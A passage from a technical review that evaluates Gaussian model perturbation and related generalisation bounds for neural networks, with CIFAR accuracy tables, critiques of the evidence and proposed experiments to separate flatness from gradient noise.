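which penalises parameters at which noise raises the training loss. For small noise, the penalty is about $\rho s^2/2$ times the trace of the training loss's Hessian. At each step, SGD estimates the expectation with $k$ random noise vectors. This takes $k+1$ forward passes, one at the current parameters and $k$ at perturbed ones. With $k=3$, training took about 1.76 times as long as usual. Unlike SGLD, GMP uses the noise only to compute the loss and does not add it to the parameters.

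Wang and Mao trained two image classifiers for 200 epochs with $\rho=0.5$ and $s=0.03$. The table gives mean test accuracy (%) over ten runs. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels. Adversarial model perturbation (AMP) resembles GMP but penalises the worst small change to the parameters instead of the average one.

| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
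|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added regularisation method | 93.68 | 72.16 | 94.98 | 75.69 |
| MixUp | 94.52 | 73.19 | 95.91 | 78.22 |
| AMP | 94.35 | 74.40 | 96.03 | 78.49 |
| GMP, 3 noise vectors | 94.33 | 74.45 | 95.64 | 78.05 |
| GMP, 10 noise vectors | 94.45 | 75.09 | 95.71 | 78.07 |

The largest gain is 2.93 points, for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.3 points, so chance variation can't explain that gain. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, GMP improved on the baseline by 0.2 to 0.4 points but did worse than AMP for both networks, although the paper's appendix states that GMP did best there.

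The figures for the other methods, apparently including the baseline, come from a 2021 paper on AMP by Zheng, Zhang and Mao. Wang and Mao matched the main training settings but did not rerun those methods, so differences in code could explain some of the smaller gains. MixUp has no explicit flatness penalty but slightly outperforms GMP in three of the table's four columns, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that flatness is responsible.

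Perturbing the parameters also adds noise to the gradient. To first order, the gradient at $w+\delta$ differs from the gradient at $w$ by the Hessian times $\delta$, which averages to zero but varies from step to step. This noise might itself help generalisation. Comparing three noise vectors with ten gives some evidence against this, because ten produce less gradient noise for the same average penalty. Accuracy with ten was higher for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, slightly lower on SVHN and almost the same for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Using the noise vectors in opposite pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, would be a better test, because the first-order gradient noise would cancel while the curvature penalty remained.

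It is also unclear whether GMP reduces the flatness term in the theorem. The tables give test accuracy but no Hessian traces, and GMP flattens only the training loss, whereas the theorem's term depends on the difference in flatness between the training and test losses. Suppose the Hessian trace is 1,000 on the training data and 5,000 on the test data. Reducing the training trace to 100 without changing the test trace would increase the difference from 4,000 to 4,900, and so increase the term. GMP's noise also has a fixed standard deviation of 0.03 per parameter, while the theorem's noise accumulates during training and may end up much larger, so a loss that is flat at GMP's noise level may still be steep at the theorem's.

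### Lower bounds on the same training run

Xiong and colleagues use the noisy iterates of T2pm-SGD only in their analysis, so it is not a training method despite its name. Except in the clipping test, they trained networks with ordinary SGD and computed different bounds for them. They used a three-layer network on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with $R=1$ and virtual noise of standard deviation 0.005.

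Their bound adds fresh noise and stayed nearly constant during training, while the other bound rose steadily because its noise accumulates. After 10,000 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per parameter, compared with 0.005 for fresh noise, which makes the flatness term 10,000 times as large in the small-noise approximation. Both curves describe the same trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how to make a network generalise better. It also doesn't establish a tighter guarantee, because the proofs of their bound contain the errors described earlier.

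Xiong and colleagues also varied network size. Widening the MNIST network from 64 to 512 units lowered their bound, while increasing the number of filters in AlexNet's first layer from 32 to 96 raised it slightly. The measured generalisation gap stayed small and fairly stable in both cases, so the changes in the bound did not correspond to any clear change in generalisation.

### Separating the explanations

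If a method lowers a term in the bound and improves accuracy, that is some evidence that the term is relevant. The evidence is stronger if the generalisation gap changes at a fixed training loss, because all the methods that suppress memorisation can also shrink the gap by fitting less. Raising the term is also a useful test. In GMP, a negative $\rho$ would reward sharp solutions, so if flatness controls generalisation, the gap should widen as $\rho$ moves from positive to negative at the same training loss.

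Such an experiment would have to account for the scale of the weights when measuring curvature. In a layer followed by normalisation, doubling all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the layer's curvature by four. A network could therefore reduce GMP's penalty partly by growing its weights, with no effect on generalisation. Fixing the norm of those weights during training would prevent this.

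Experiments with batch size count against the trajectory term as a general explanation. Peng and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced the generalisation gap even though they raised Wang and Mao's trajectory term. Better generalisation therefore doesn't require a lower value of this term. The term may still matter when other things are equal, but these experiments don't separate its effect from that of flatness, which also changes with batch size.

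A training method's success doesn't make the bound it was derived from numerically useful. Wang and Mao's optimised bound depends on the cube root of the Hessian trace, so halving the trace lowers the bound by only 21 per cent, for example from 20 to about 16.

Chatterjee and Zielinski's coherence theorem covers average gradients, not medians, and its explicit penalty hardly changes over the range of coherence they measured. Even so, using median gradients cut the generalisation gap on the half-noise dataset by two thirds.
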